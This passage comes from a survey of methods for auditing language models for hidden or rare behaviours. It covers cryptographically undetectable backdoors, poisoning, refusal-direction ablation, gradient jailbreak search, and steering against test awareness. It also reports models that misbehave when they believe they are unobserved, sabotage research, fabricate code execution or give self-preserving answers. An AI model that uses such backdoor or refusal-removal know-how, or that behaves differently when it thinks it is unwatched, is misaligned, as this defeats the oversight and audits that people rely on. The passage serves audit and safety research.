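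The twins have the same output probabilities for every input, so they also have the same behavioural boundaries. An auditor who only wants to know where the behaviour switches therefore doesn't need to tell them apart, but would need to in order to find out what causes the switch. He and colleagues also ran live audits of this kind on refusal in language models.

### Backdoors that cryptography hides

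Information distance measures the evidence that tests could provide, but not the computing power an auditor would need to find or interpret it. In some cases the evidence exists, but no practical amount of computing will uncover it.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor and keeps its key. With the key, it can slightly change any application, such as by altering the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves it.

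The first construction uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign any message, anyone can check the signature with a public key, and nobody without the secret key can feasibly forge one. The company adds a signature checker to the model. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and changes the output if the signature is valid. An auditor with black-box access would have to forge a signature to see anything unusual.

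This works for any classifier, provided that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

White-box access helps only partly. Goldwasser and colleagues don't disguise the checker, so an auditor who studies the network may notice it. But they prove that even an auditor with the full description of the network can't feasibly find an input on which the original and backdoored models differ. An auditor who noticed the checker could report a hidden trigger, but couldn't feasibly produce the pair of neighbouring inputs that would show where the model's behaviour changes.

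Srivastava describes a trigger that gives less protection. It consists of two strings, one produced by applying a secret function to the other. A black-box auditor can't compute the function, but an auditor who extracted it from the weights could make as many triggers as they liked.

Goldwasser and colleagues' second construction also withstands white-box inspection. It applies to random Fourier features, a method for training a network with one hidden layer. The weights into that layer are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the weights out of it. The company runs the method faithfully on the bank's data but tampers with the random weights, drawing them from a distribution that looks normal but conceals a secret direction. Adding the key to an input flips the sign of every hidden unit, which reverses the decision. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many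 dimensions) are hard to solve, no efficient test can distinguish this network from one trained without tampering, even given all the weights and the training data.

A similar construction works for simple networks with ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. It relies on the hardness of sparse principal component analysis, the problem of detecting a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables.

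These white-box results cover small classifiers whose random weights never change. Training a language model changes its initial weights many times, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor of this kind could survive that. Most natural versions of the signature backdoor do survive further training. The white-box backdoor's key also works on every input, so someone who obtained one altered application and its original could work out the key and use it on any other application. The signature backdoor does not have this weakness.

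### Do the hardness assumptions still stand?

All these proofs are conditional, since nobody has proved that one-way functions exist or that the lattice problems are hard. The lattice assumption came under scrutiny on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography. One gives a quantum algorithm for problems about structured lattices, which have extra algebraic regularity that makes encryption more efficient. The algorithm is faster than any earlier method at very large sizes.

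Goldwasser and colleagues' proof relies on arbitrary lattices, which need not have that regularity. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), Anthropic reported no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack by ordinary computers on mainstream systems that use either kind of lattice. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that the other three papers increased Anthropic's confidence in unstructured lattices. The assumption behind the white-box proof therefore still stands.

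Even against structured lattices, the attack is far from practical. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, one of Goldwasser's co-authors on the backdoor paper, says in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) that it would matter only if there were quantum computers larger than the Earth. The new algorithm doesn't directly affect the signature backdoor, which can use any one-way function, or the ReLU backdoor, which doesn't depend on lattices.

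### What poisoned training data can hide

The company in Goldwasser and colleagues' example controls the whole training process. An outsider who can only add bad examples to the training data has much less power to hide a trigger. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies attacks in which the rule that defines the triggers reaches the model only through the labels of those examples. If training on the examples teaches the model the rule, an auditor with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training, so the attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard for the auditor to learn this way.

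Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023 as inputs. In the easy version, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models classified new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the auditor's reconstructions reached 85% to 93%. In the hard version, the rule used a weighted sum of all 16 numbers with secret weights. The attacker's models partly memorised their training examples, but neither the models nor the reconstructions did better than chance on new lists. The models' failure also suggests that an attacker would struggle to install randomly scattered triggers like Srivastava's through poisoned data.

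The auditor in Kaneko's proof already has labelled examples of triggers. A real auditor may lack these, but can sometimes get them through white-box access. In another experiment, Kaneko used an existing method to search a model's internals for likely trigger strings, then labelled prompts by whether the model responded to them. The auditor needed no more examples than with perfect labels when the trigger was one or two strings, but when it was a combination of ten strings, most attempts failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples.

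Kaneko's result doesn't protect an auditor against a dishonest developer, who can write a trigger directly into the weights. Kaneko cites a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues that does this in a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest making the developer prove that it ran the agreed training procedure. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in the procedure, because their white-box backdoor changes only those numbers.

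## What do token probabilities and fine-tuning interfaces add?

An auditor who only samples replies can easily miss rare behaviour, even when no cryptography hides it. Token probabilities and fine-tuning, which some interfaces offer, can help without giving the auditor a copy of the weights.

### What a probability shows that a sample does not

Suppose a model gives a particular harmful reply to a prompt with probability one in a million. An auditor who samples 1,000 replies has a 99.9% chance of missing it. With access to token probabilities, the auditor can supply the reply and calculate its probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, which a single run of the model provides. For example, a reply of twenty tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a probability of about one in a million.

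Token probabilities also let the auditor compare prompts that look equally safe. If the harmful reply has probability 10⁻¹² after one prompt and 10⁻⁴ after another, a few hundred sampled replies to each will probably all be refusals, but the second prompt is much nearer the boundary.

But the auditor has to know which reply to look for. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested whether Claude models would explain how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, they computed the probability of one fixed sentence. This gives only a lower bound on p(x), the probability of a harmful reply to prompt x, because it leaves out other wordings that would be just as harmful, such as the same instructions with the ingredients in a different order. If a thousand such wordings each have a probability of one in a million, p(x)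 is one in a thousand, but the calculation for a single wording gives one in a million.

Jones and colleagues also measured the probability of a single revealing word, such as an ingredient, given the words before it. These probabilities are larger, but they apply only once the reply has reached that point. For example, a model might almost never begin the sentence that names the ingredient, but name it 90% of the time when it does.

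### Forecasting behaviour that no test has shown

Jones and colleagues use these probabilities to predict what will happen when a model receives far more prompts than its developer can test. Let Q(n) be the probability of the behaviour that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. The forecast assumes that, once n is large,

−log(−log Q(n))

rises in a straight line with log n. The method fits the line to the ten highest probabilities in the test set and extends it.

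For example, suppose the top 1% of prompts reach a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% reach 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method assumes that it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in n. The forecast is then about 1 in 460 for the top 0.01% of prompts and 1 in 60 for the top 0.001%.

An auditor looking for boundaries would most like to know how many prompts lie above τ when none of the tested ones do. Jones and colleagues forecast this from the probabilities of revealing words, and were typically off by a factor of six or seven. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of thousands. Using fixed sentences and at most 1,000 test prompts, they also forecast the probability for the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. These forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time.

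A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku didn't need a fixed sentence, because it sampled replies and checked for the revealing word anywhere in the text. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt's probability of producing that word would exceed 0.5, but each prompt required at least 100 samples.

In all these tests, the later prompts came from the same source as the earlier ones, but real users may write differently, and attackers adapt. The forecast would also fail if the model had a hidden trigger, because the ten riskiest ordinary prompts might give no hint of it. Even a correct forecast gives only the frequency of prompts beyond the boundary, so the auditor still has to find them.

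### Estimating the rate for one prompt

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, remove the need for a fixed reply. They make an altered copy of the model that gives harmful replies more readily, sample from the copy, and correct for the alteration. If q is the altered model's probability for a reply, and h is 1 when a judge finds the reply harmful and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k replies is

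p̂(x) = (1/k) · Σᵢ [P(yᵢ | x)/q(yᵢ | x)] · h(yᵢ)

Statisticians call this importance sampling. If the altered model gives a particular harmful reply 30% of the time and the original gives it 0.003% of the time, each appearance in the altered model's output counts as 0.0001 of a case.

Angell and colleagues tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when decoding always picked the most likely token. With 10,000 samples per request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. Importance sampling produced estimates similar to those from brute-force sampling, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

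Another model then reworded each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. When Phi-4, a Microsoft model, was asked how best to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million. For the worst rewording, which meant much the same thing, the estimate was 0.19. With τ at 0.1 and distance measured by meaning, these two prompts form a behavioural boundary. A few sampled answers to the original question would almost certainly not have revealed it.

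The highest of 25 estimates may be high partly by luck, but ordinary sampling of the worst rewordings gave results in line with the estimates. The very low estimates are less certain, since 10,000 ordinary samples are too few to check a rate of one in a million. The method can also miss harmful replies that the altered model rarely gives.

Angell and colleagues altered their models by adding a vector to the activations, which requires white-box access. They leave to future work a version that uses only token probabilities and the start of the reply.

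### Tilting the next token

Skapars and Manino (2026), in *BLOOM-WILT*, alter a model's replies using little more than its token probabilities, although their aim is to find examples rather than estimate rates. They extend Bloom, the automated auditor described earlier. At each step, they read the model's probabilities for the next token twice: once in the ordinary conversation, and once after adding an instruction to show the behaviour and a few opening words that begin to do so. The score for each token is

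log P(token | conversation) + β · log P(token | conversation with the instruction)

and the program turns these scores back into probabilities before it picks a token. A larger β gives the instruction more influence. Suppose "Sorry" and "Sure" have probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 in the ordinary conversation, and 0.05 and 0.95 with the instruction. "Sure" then rises from 2% to 28% at β = 1 and to 88% at β = 2.

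A "naturalness floor" excludes any token that would be too unlikely in the ordinary conversation. This keeps the replies plausible. However, an auditor estimating rates by importance sampling would have to drop the floor, because it rules out some replies the original model can give. The full method also revises the auditor's messages after each round, based on which earlier conversations scored best.

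Skapars and Manino tested four small open models on eight behaviours, with 100 scenarios for each. With the same computing time, the full method beat ordinary Bloom in 30 of the 32 combinations of model and behaviour. For encouragement of self-harm by Qwen3.5 4B, the score rose from 51% to 100%. Tilting alone raised it to 99.5%, and revising the messages alone to 66.2%. The tilted replies were no less likely, token by token, than the ordinary ones.

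These percentages are a judge's average scores for replies selected from several attempts, so they don't measure how often the behaviour occurs. To find out how many ordinary replies one tilted reply replaces, Skapars and Manino sampled ordinary replies until one scored as well. This took between 11 and 898 replies, depending on the model and behaviour. On Qwen3.5 4B, tilting raised the scores for political bias and self-harm encouragement by similar amounts, 48 and 44 points, but matching a tilted reply took 63 ordinary replies for political bias and 898 for self-harm encouragement. An auditor therefore can't infer how rare a behaviour is from how much tilting raises its score.

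Because the method alters the sampling, the auditor still has to reproduce the behaviour in the unmodified model. The method also requires the probabilities of possible next tokens and control over which one comes next, so it can't be used through an interface that returns only text.

Auditors can sometimes estimate the probability of a rare behaviour without token probabilities. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used only queries to do this on twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their method, RareTrap, starts with random prompts and keeps those with the most extreme replies. It then varies these to produce a new set of prompts whose replies are all at least as extreme, and repeats. If each round keeps a tenth of the prompts, and 30% of the current set reaches the target after two rounds, the estimated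 probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.003. In some cases 200 queries were enough.

This works because Eshra and colleagues study overlong and repetitive replies, which vary in degree. Like the evolutionary searches described earlier, the method gets no guidance towards an all-or-nothing trigger. It also draws its prompts as strings of tokens using a second model's vocabulary, so the results help compare models but don't estimate how often users will see the behaviour.

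### Training a model to see what it already tends to do

Fine-tuning provides a different kind of evidence, which is how easily a model learns a behaviour. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, distinguish teaching a model something new from elicitation, which brings out something already there. Before training, a model with a latent ability and a model without it may perform equally badly. Donoway and colleagues measure how much information the training adds:

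EDL = Σᵢ [ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − L(θ*)]

Here ℓ is the model's loss on example i just before it trains on that example, which is minus the log of the probability the model gives to the right answer. L(θ*) is the final model's average loss on new examples. Suppose two models start with a loss of 6 bits and end at 1. The first has losses of 6, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, which exceed the final loss by a total of 6 bits. The second has losses of 6, 5, 5, 4, 2 and 1, for a total excess of 17 bits, which suggests that it had more to learn. An early improvement can mislead, though, because a model may only be learning the format of the answers.

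*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* applies a related idea to things a model is able to do but seldom does. The auditor:

1. Collects a few hundred blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, without any trigger.
2. Picks a random fraction f of the trainable parameters and freezes the rest. In the tests on larger models, the trainable parameters belong to an adapter, a small set of extra weights, so 5% means 5% of the adapter.
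3. Trains for about 100 steps, pausing at intervals to ask new questions and have a judge score the answers for the behaviour.
4. Divides the final score by the score after training all the trainable parameters. A ratio near 1 means that the fraction f was enough.
5. Repeats this with a control, which is either a model that should lack the behaviour or a set of examples of some other behaviour.

The limit on how many parameters are trained matters because the hidden tendency shows up at intermediate numbers. With too few, the model learns nothing, and with all of them, almost any model learns the behaviour.

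The first test used five model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw. All were based on Qwen3 8B. Each showed its flaw, such as ignoring a danger the user had mentioned, only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the replies. Each had a control trained to behave well regardless of the system prompt.

Ten prompt-based attacks failed to distinguish the flawed models from their controls. Five started the model's reply with words such as "Honestly, the real reason I agree with flawed arguments is", and the other five had the model continue a description of an assistant with the flaw. But when only 5% of the parameters were fine-tuned, every flawed model scored higher than its control.

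However, the attacks were a weak test of what prompts can do. They were designed to make each model describe its flaw, and none of them included the condition that triggers it. An auditor who tried a system prompt saying that replies went out unreviewed would probably have seen the flaw directly. The attack prompts also described the flaw, so a model without it could easily give a matching answer.

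The second test used models that another team had built for *AuditBench*. The researchers kept the seven of thirteen models that showed their hidden behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, a threshold registered in advance. They then trained each model on a behaviour that was related to its hidden one but not the same. For instance, they trained a model that was sceptical of AI laws to dismiss safety checks and urge rapid deployment of advanced AI. All seven models learned the related behaviour more readily than Qwen3 14B, the model they were built from. The difference was clearest with 10% to 20% of the adapter.

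The third test covered flaws that nobody had planted. One was the fabricated code execution that Chowdhury and colleagues found in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The controls were two behaviours their search never found, lashing out and recommending hard drugs. Before training, the model scored at most 1 out of 100 on the test questions for each of the three behaviours. With 5% of the adapter, the ratio was 0.64 for fabricated code execution (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.78) and 0.00 for the other two. Lashing out first appeared at 10% of the adapter, and recommending hard drugs at 15%.

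A similar test on Google's Gemma 3 27B, which can express apparent distress after several turns of conversation, gave a ratio of 0.89 for distress at 5%. It gave 0.00 for two controls, answering in Greek and constantly mentioning birds. The 0.89 is inflated because Gemma already scored 15 for distress before any training, compared with 39 after full training, so it would have had a ratio of 0.38 with no training. Subtracting the starting score from both the 5% score and the full-training score lowers the ratio to about 0.83, still far above the controls.

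### What a changed model shows about the original

A behaviour that appears only after fine-tuning belongs to the new model, so it doesn't show where the original model's behaviour changes. Faster learning is still evidence that the original is disposed towards the behaviour, but it doesn't show which prompts trigger it, or whether any real prompt does. Jones and colleagues make a similar point about optimising for a behaviour in general, which can find cases too rare to matter and miss real ones.

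Even the inference to a disposition depends on the controls, because something else may have made learning faster:

| Test | Control | What else differed |
|---|---|---|
| Five Qwen3 8B models | Twins without the flaw | The twins trained on half as many examples |
| Seven *AuditBench* models | Qwen3 14B | The control had none of the extra training |
| Gemma and distress | Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B | Different developers, data and training |
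| Qwen3.6 and fabricated execution | Two other behaviours in the same model | A different model wrote the control examples |

In the last test, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the examples of fabricated execution and DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the others, so one writer's style may have been easier for Qwen3.6 to learn. The behaviours also differ, since a false claim to have run code can look much like an ordinary helpful answer, whereas safety training directly discourages recommending hard drugs. An auditor with token probabilities could check for these differences by measuring how likely the model is to produce each set of examples before fine-tuning, then choose controls with similar starting probabilities.

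A better design would train a suspect model and a control model on both the suspected behaviour and a control behaviour, with all examples written by the same writer. The suspect model's lead over the control model should then be larger on the suspected behaviour than on the control behaviour. The researchers came close to this by training each of their five flawed models on all five behaviours. When only 5% of parameters were trained, every model except the one trained to leave tasks unfinished learned its own flaw nearly as well as with full training, but not the other behaviours. The tests on Gemma and Qwen3.6 did not cross models with behaviours in this way.

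The limit on parameters could also create a broad behaviour that the model did not have before. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (2025) reports that models trained to write insecure code became most broadly misaligned when their adapters were of intermediate size. It suggests that a tight limit pushes a model towards a general change of character rather than a narrow skill. This effect alone can't explain why a flawed model learned faster than a control under the same limit, but it is a reason to compare a model with a control before treating a high score as a sign of a hidden flaw.

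*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* does not compare the method with other auditing methods in a realistic audit, or establish how often the method gives false alarms or misses a flaw. An auditor also couldn't run it through an ordinary fine-tuning interface, because these interfaces don't let customers freeze a random share of the parameters. The researchers suggest that providers could add this option, which would let auditors use the method without seeing the weights.

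The method may be most useful for deciding what to search for in the original model. In Lamerton and Roger's secret-loyalty audits, the auditor had to guess both a politician and a condition. Training examples don't need to include the condition, so an auditor with 100 candidate politicians could in principle run 100 training tests instead of trying 2,000 politician-condition pairs. The auditor would then look for the condition only for the politicians that stood out. Nobody seems to have tried this, and the *AuditBench* model with a secret loyalty was one of the six that failed the filter.

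## What do activations, gradients and weights add?

When fine-tuning shows that a model is disposed towards a behaviour, the auditor still has to find a prompt that brings it out. White-box access can speed up the search, because gradients help the auditor choose which prompts to try. The auditor can also read and change the model's activations to learn what the behaviour depends on.

### Searching with gradients

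A gradient-guided search starts from a prompt that the model refuses and a target reply, such as one that opens with "Sure, here is". The auditor tries to reduce the loss L = −log P(target | prompt), which falls as the target becomes more likely. The model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the gradient shows how fast L changes with each number. If the auditor swaps token a for token b at one position, L changes by roughly

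(e_b − e_a) · g

where e_a and e_b are the two embeddings and g is the gradient at that position. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with e_b − e_a = (0.5, −0.2) and g = (−2, 1). The estimated change is −1.2, so the swap should make the target about 3.3 times as likely.

With gradients, the auditor can run Qwen3 8B forwards and backwards once on a twenty-token prompt, then rank all roughly 3 million prompts that differ from it by one token. The ranking is crude because gradients accurately predict the effects of small changes only, and replacing a token is a large change. The auditor therefore tests a few hundred of the top candidates, keeps the best and repeats.

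A suitable prompt may still exist even if the search fails. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner demonstrated this problem for image classifiers in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which examined nine recent defences against altered images. Seven relied on misleading gradients, for example by including a rounding step whose gradient is almost always zero. The researchers worked around these gradients, for instance by using smooth approximations of such steps, and broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly. A hidden trigger can defeat a gradient search, as it does an evolutionary one, because the gradient at an ordinary prompt may not point towards any part of the trigger phrase.

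### Reading activations

A linear probe is a formula that estimates some property of the input from the activations h:

s = w · h + b

If s is above zero, the probe classes the property as present. The auditor sets w and b from labelled examples, often by making w the difference between the average activations of two groups. For example, if the activations average (3, 1) on test prompts and (1, 1) on real users' prompts, then w is (2, 0), and b = −4 puts the cut-off halfway between the groups. A new prompt with activations (2.5, 4) scores 1, so the probe classes it as a test.

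*Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) explains why an auditor might prefer a probe to asking the model whether a conversation looks like a test. The question is itself a sign of a test, so it may create the suspicion the auditor wants to measure.

A probe responds to whatever separated its training examples, which may have nothing to do with the behaviour being audited. If the test prompts were all more formal than the real ones, the probe may be measuring formality. Auditors can check for this by running the probe on harmless prompts that resemble the bad ones, like the pairs in *XSTest*. Even a small error rate matters when the behaviour is rare. If one conversation in 10,000 is bad, and a probe catches every bad one but also flags 1% of the harmless ones, about 99% of its flags are false alarms.

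To train a probe, the auditor must already have a property in mind. A sparse autoencoder doesn't require one. It is a second network that learns a long list of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation from a few of them:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

The activation is written as a sum of features (d), each multiplied by a number (z), and most of the z values are zero. For example, the activation for a question about a bank's rules might be 0.9 times a "finance" feature plus 0.4 times a "formal instructions" feature. The auditor names each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, and can then check which features differ between two prompts on either side of a boundary.

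Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, trained one dictionary of 65,536 features on four models together. For each new model, they trained a second dictionary on what the shared one failed to rebuild. To test this, they planted hidden objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand, in versions of Mistral and Qwen2.5. In both models, the planted objective was the top-ranked feature of the second dictionary, and intervening on the model's activations reduced the planted behaviour to zero. Two standard methods, retrained for Mistral, didn't rank the objective first.

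The shared dictionary left 31% to 53% of the variance in activations unexplained for the models used to train it, and 59% and 73% for the two new models. A behaviour could depend on the unexplained part, and the second dictionary covers only some of it. Wu and Che also treat the automatically generated feature names as hypotheses, because one feature can respond to several unrelated things or to a superficial cue.

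### Changing activations

Reading activations shows what accompanies a behaviour. To find out what the behaviour depends on, the auditor can add a direction to the activations (steering) or remove it (ablation). For a direction r of length 1, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formulas:

- Steering: h′ = h + αr
- Ablation: h′ = h − (h · r)r

If h is (3, 4) and r is (1, 0), steering with α = 2 gives (5, 4) and ablation gives (0, 4). An auditor who can edit the weights can make the ablation permanent by removing r from everything the model's layers write to these activations.

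In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), removing one direction from each chat model's activations at every layer effectively disabled the model's ability to refuse harmful requests, and adding that direction made the model refuse harmless ones.

He and colleagues turned this finding into a claim they could certify, namely that removing some direction stops a model from refusing more than 90% of harmful requests. They audited seven small open models, five of which refused most harmful requests. For each of these five, they:

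1. Computed 115 to 195 candidate directions. Each was the difference between the average activations on 256 harmful and 256 harmless instructions, at one layer and one of the last five positions in the prompt.
2. Tried every candidate on 24 instructions, and the best twelve on 100 instructions each.
3. Registered the best six, with a prediction of how many queries the certificate would need.
4. Drew harmful requests at random, removed a registered direction while the model replied, and stopped once the evidence was strong enough to keep the chance of certifying a false claim at 5% or less.

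They repeated the process for the converse claim, that adding some direction makes a model refuse more than 90% of harmless requests. They certified both claims for all five models:

| Model | Harmful requests refused: before → after removal | Queries needed | Harmless requests refused: before → after addition | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 64.7% → 1.4% | 200 | 7.5% → 94.5% | 886 |
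| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 90.6% → 0.2% | 120 | 6.9% → 97.9% | 120 |
| Granite 3.1 2B | 80.8% → 0.5% | 192 | 0.9% → 98.0% | 328 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 84.3% → 0.0% | 120 | 1.8% → 99.5% | 120 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.3% → 0.2% | 200 | 0.8% → 99.8% | 120 |

Each audit of removal needed roughly 4,200 to 6,100 replies, including preparation. Steps 1 to 3 took 2,760 to 4,680 replies to screen the candidates and another 1,200 to compare the best twelve. Removal then took 120 to 200 queries.

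The fresh queries in step 4 are still worth running, because the best of many candidates may rank first by luck. He et al. measured this effect in a related audit, which looked for small sets of components that carry out a task. When they tested every candidate set on the same 100 prompts and relied on the best score, they accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time. With 2,000 prompts, they still accepted such claims 16% of the time.

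The refusal audits counted a reply as a refusal if its first twelve tokens contained one of 23 phrases, such as "I cannot". A nonsensical reply would therefore not count as a refusal. Ablation can cause such replies, as *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) observed in one model. Because He and colleagues recorded only whether each reply contained a refusal phrase, their figures show that refusals disappeared but not how often the models gave harmful answers.

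The certificates also show that one direction is enough, but they don't rule out others. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computes a separate direction for each set of requests that a model should decline, and argues that refusal involves more than one direction. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) finds that in models that reason before answering, removing a single direction doesn't separate refusal from general abilities as cleanly. So the result for five small chat models may not hold for newer systems.

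### From an altered activation to a real prompt

When editing an activation flips a model's behaviour, the edited activation may be one that no real prompt produces. In the models that Wu and Che studied, each activation is a list of 3,584 or 4,096 numbers, and real prompts produce only some of the possible lists. Users can send prompts but can't edit activations, so an auditor has located a boundary of the deployed system only after finding a real prompt that flips the behaviour.

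An auditor can use the direction as a guide to which prompts to test. Suppose the score h · r averages 8 on requests that a model refuses and 2 on requests that it answers, and steering suggests that the behaviour switches at about 5. The auditor can then:

1. Write 1,000 rewordings of a refused request and compute the score of each. This takes one run of the model per prompt, with no replies to sample or judge.
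2. Take the ten rewordings with the lowest scores and sample forty replies to each from the unmodified model. This needs 400 replies, whereas testing every rewording would need 40,000.
3. If the model still refuses, use gradients to search for rewordings with lower scores.
4. If the model complies with a rewording, check that it still makes the same request, then bisect the path between it and the original.

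A successful search gives the auditor two neighbouring prompts on opposite sides of the boundary, so the report doesn't have to rely on the edited model. If the auditor finds no rewording that works, they can report that refusal depends on the direction and describe the failed search. They can't claim that no such prompt exists, since a prompt might cause compliance in a way the score doesn't capture.

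### Models that recognise tests

The gap between altered activations and real inputs is especially important when a model can recognise tests, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behaves differently in them. Suppose a model refuses requests from level 4 upwards in conversations that look like tests, but only from level 5 in conversations that look real. Every strategy that looks like a test will put the boundary at level 4 and miss that the model grants level 4 requests from real users.

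The signs of a test are part of the input, so an auditor can in principle vary them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) did this with a model that adds a marker to its replies when a prompt resembles a test. Adding a line to the system prompt saying that the scenario was not an evaluation cut the rate of the marker almost to zero. A line saying that the model was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model may still be under evaluation. Steering the activations worked less well than changing the prompt. The "not an evaluation" line changes only the input, so adding it can reveal a boundary of the unmodified model.

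An auditor can't count on every model to believe such a line, so some developers instead use steering to suppress the model's internal signs of a test. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2026) checked this method on a model they had trained to write type hints, optional labels in Python code, more often in tests than in deployment. Steering made the model behave in tests as it did in deployment, even though they had computed the steering vector from the model before this training.

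Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) reports the same kind of experiment on a commercial model. Anthropic steered the model against fourteen directions. Ten were autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content", and four came from pairs of sentences such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". In the main test, 100 scenarios gave the model a chance to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence. Without steering, it mentioned being tested in more than 80% of them and never misbehaved.

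Suppressing any of the fourteen directions made the model mention tests less often. Misbehaviour rose to 8–9% for the most effective directions, but was between 0% and 5% for most. Ten random features, matched in strength to the ten autoencoder features, produced no misbehaviour, so disturbing the model doesn't by itself explain the increase. The comparison is weaker for the four directions from pairs of sentences, because Anthropic didn't match the random features to their strength.

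The effect of suppression also depended on the test. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, where the original model always mentioned being tested, suppression raised misbehaviour from zero to one or a few cases. In scenarios about financial crime, where the model mentioned being tested only 10% of the time, misbehaviour stayed at zero. Even with suppression, the final model misbehaved less than the earlier Claude Sonnet 4, whose rates were about 11% in the main test and over 40% in the sabotage test.

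Later Claude models show a similar pattern. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that suppression modestly increased cooperation with misuse and harmful system prompts, and had limited effects on other tests. Anthropic suggests that the model may be more willing to help with misuse in real conditions than in tests, or that it may recognise misuse partly by asking whether a scenario is real, in which case it would do so with real users too. Mowshowitz thinks it should be fairly easy to find out which explanation is right.

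### What suppression leaves open

A steering vector may affect more than its label suggests. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) found neurons involved in both evaluation awareness and refusal. Steering against evaluation awareness might therefore weaken refusal directly, and the model would misbehave more even if its beliefs about being tested had no effect on its behaviour. Anthropic couldn't rule out such an overlap, but considered it less likely because neither its sentence pairs nor its feature labels mentioned good or bad behaviour.

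The labels may be little help, however. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) steered an open model from OpenAI, GPT-OSS-20b, with features related to scheming and features related to sycophancy. Both raised evaluation awareness by similar amounts. An auditor can check for an overlap with refusal by subtracting the refusal direction r from the steering vector v before using it:

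v′ = v − (v · r)r

For example, if v is (0.6, 0.8) and the refusal direction r is (1, 0), removing the part of v that lies along r leaves v′ = (0, 0.8). If v affects misbehaviour but v′ doesn't, the overlap between v and r is probably responsible. The check removes only one direction, so it may miss an overlap if refusal involves several.

Steering that has little effect can also mislead an auditor. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that suppressing evaluation awareness in Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B barely changed its rate of self-preserving answers, while increasing it cut the rate from 56.7% to 39.9%. Without steering, words associated with test awareness appeared in only 0.8% of the model's replies, so suppression may have had little to remove. Results from one model also may not apply to others. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential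 Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that steering affected safety differently across several open models.

Even a clean result from suppressing features describes an altered model, so Anthropic also looked at whether the features mattered without steering. It had an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 reply ten times to each of the 100 scenarios, and set aside the replies that mentioned being tested. Among the rest, the activity of four features predicted which replies were misaligned slightly better than chance. This suggests that the features play some part in the model's natural behaviour, but it doesn't show which prompts would make the model treat a scenario as real.

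To find such prompts, an auditor could train a probe to distinguish tests from real use, rewrite the test scenarios until their probe scores resemble those of real conversations, and run them on the unmodified model. The auditor would then be locating the boundary with real inputs, though the rewriting might lower the probe's score without making the model less likely to recognise the scenarios as tests.

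### Reading activations as text

An auditor can use a second model to describe activations in words instead of training a probe. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses such a tool, called a natural language autoencoder. The two are versions of one model with different safeguards. In one scenario, a simulated user became heavily dependent on the model over many months. The model handled this well, and neither the prompts nor its replies mentioned grading, but the tool's descriptions included "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated".

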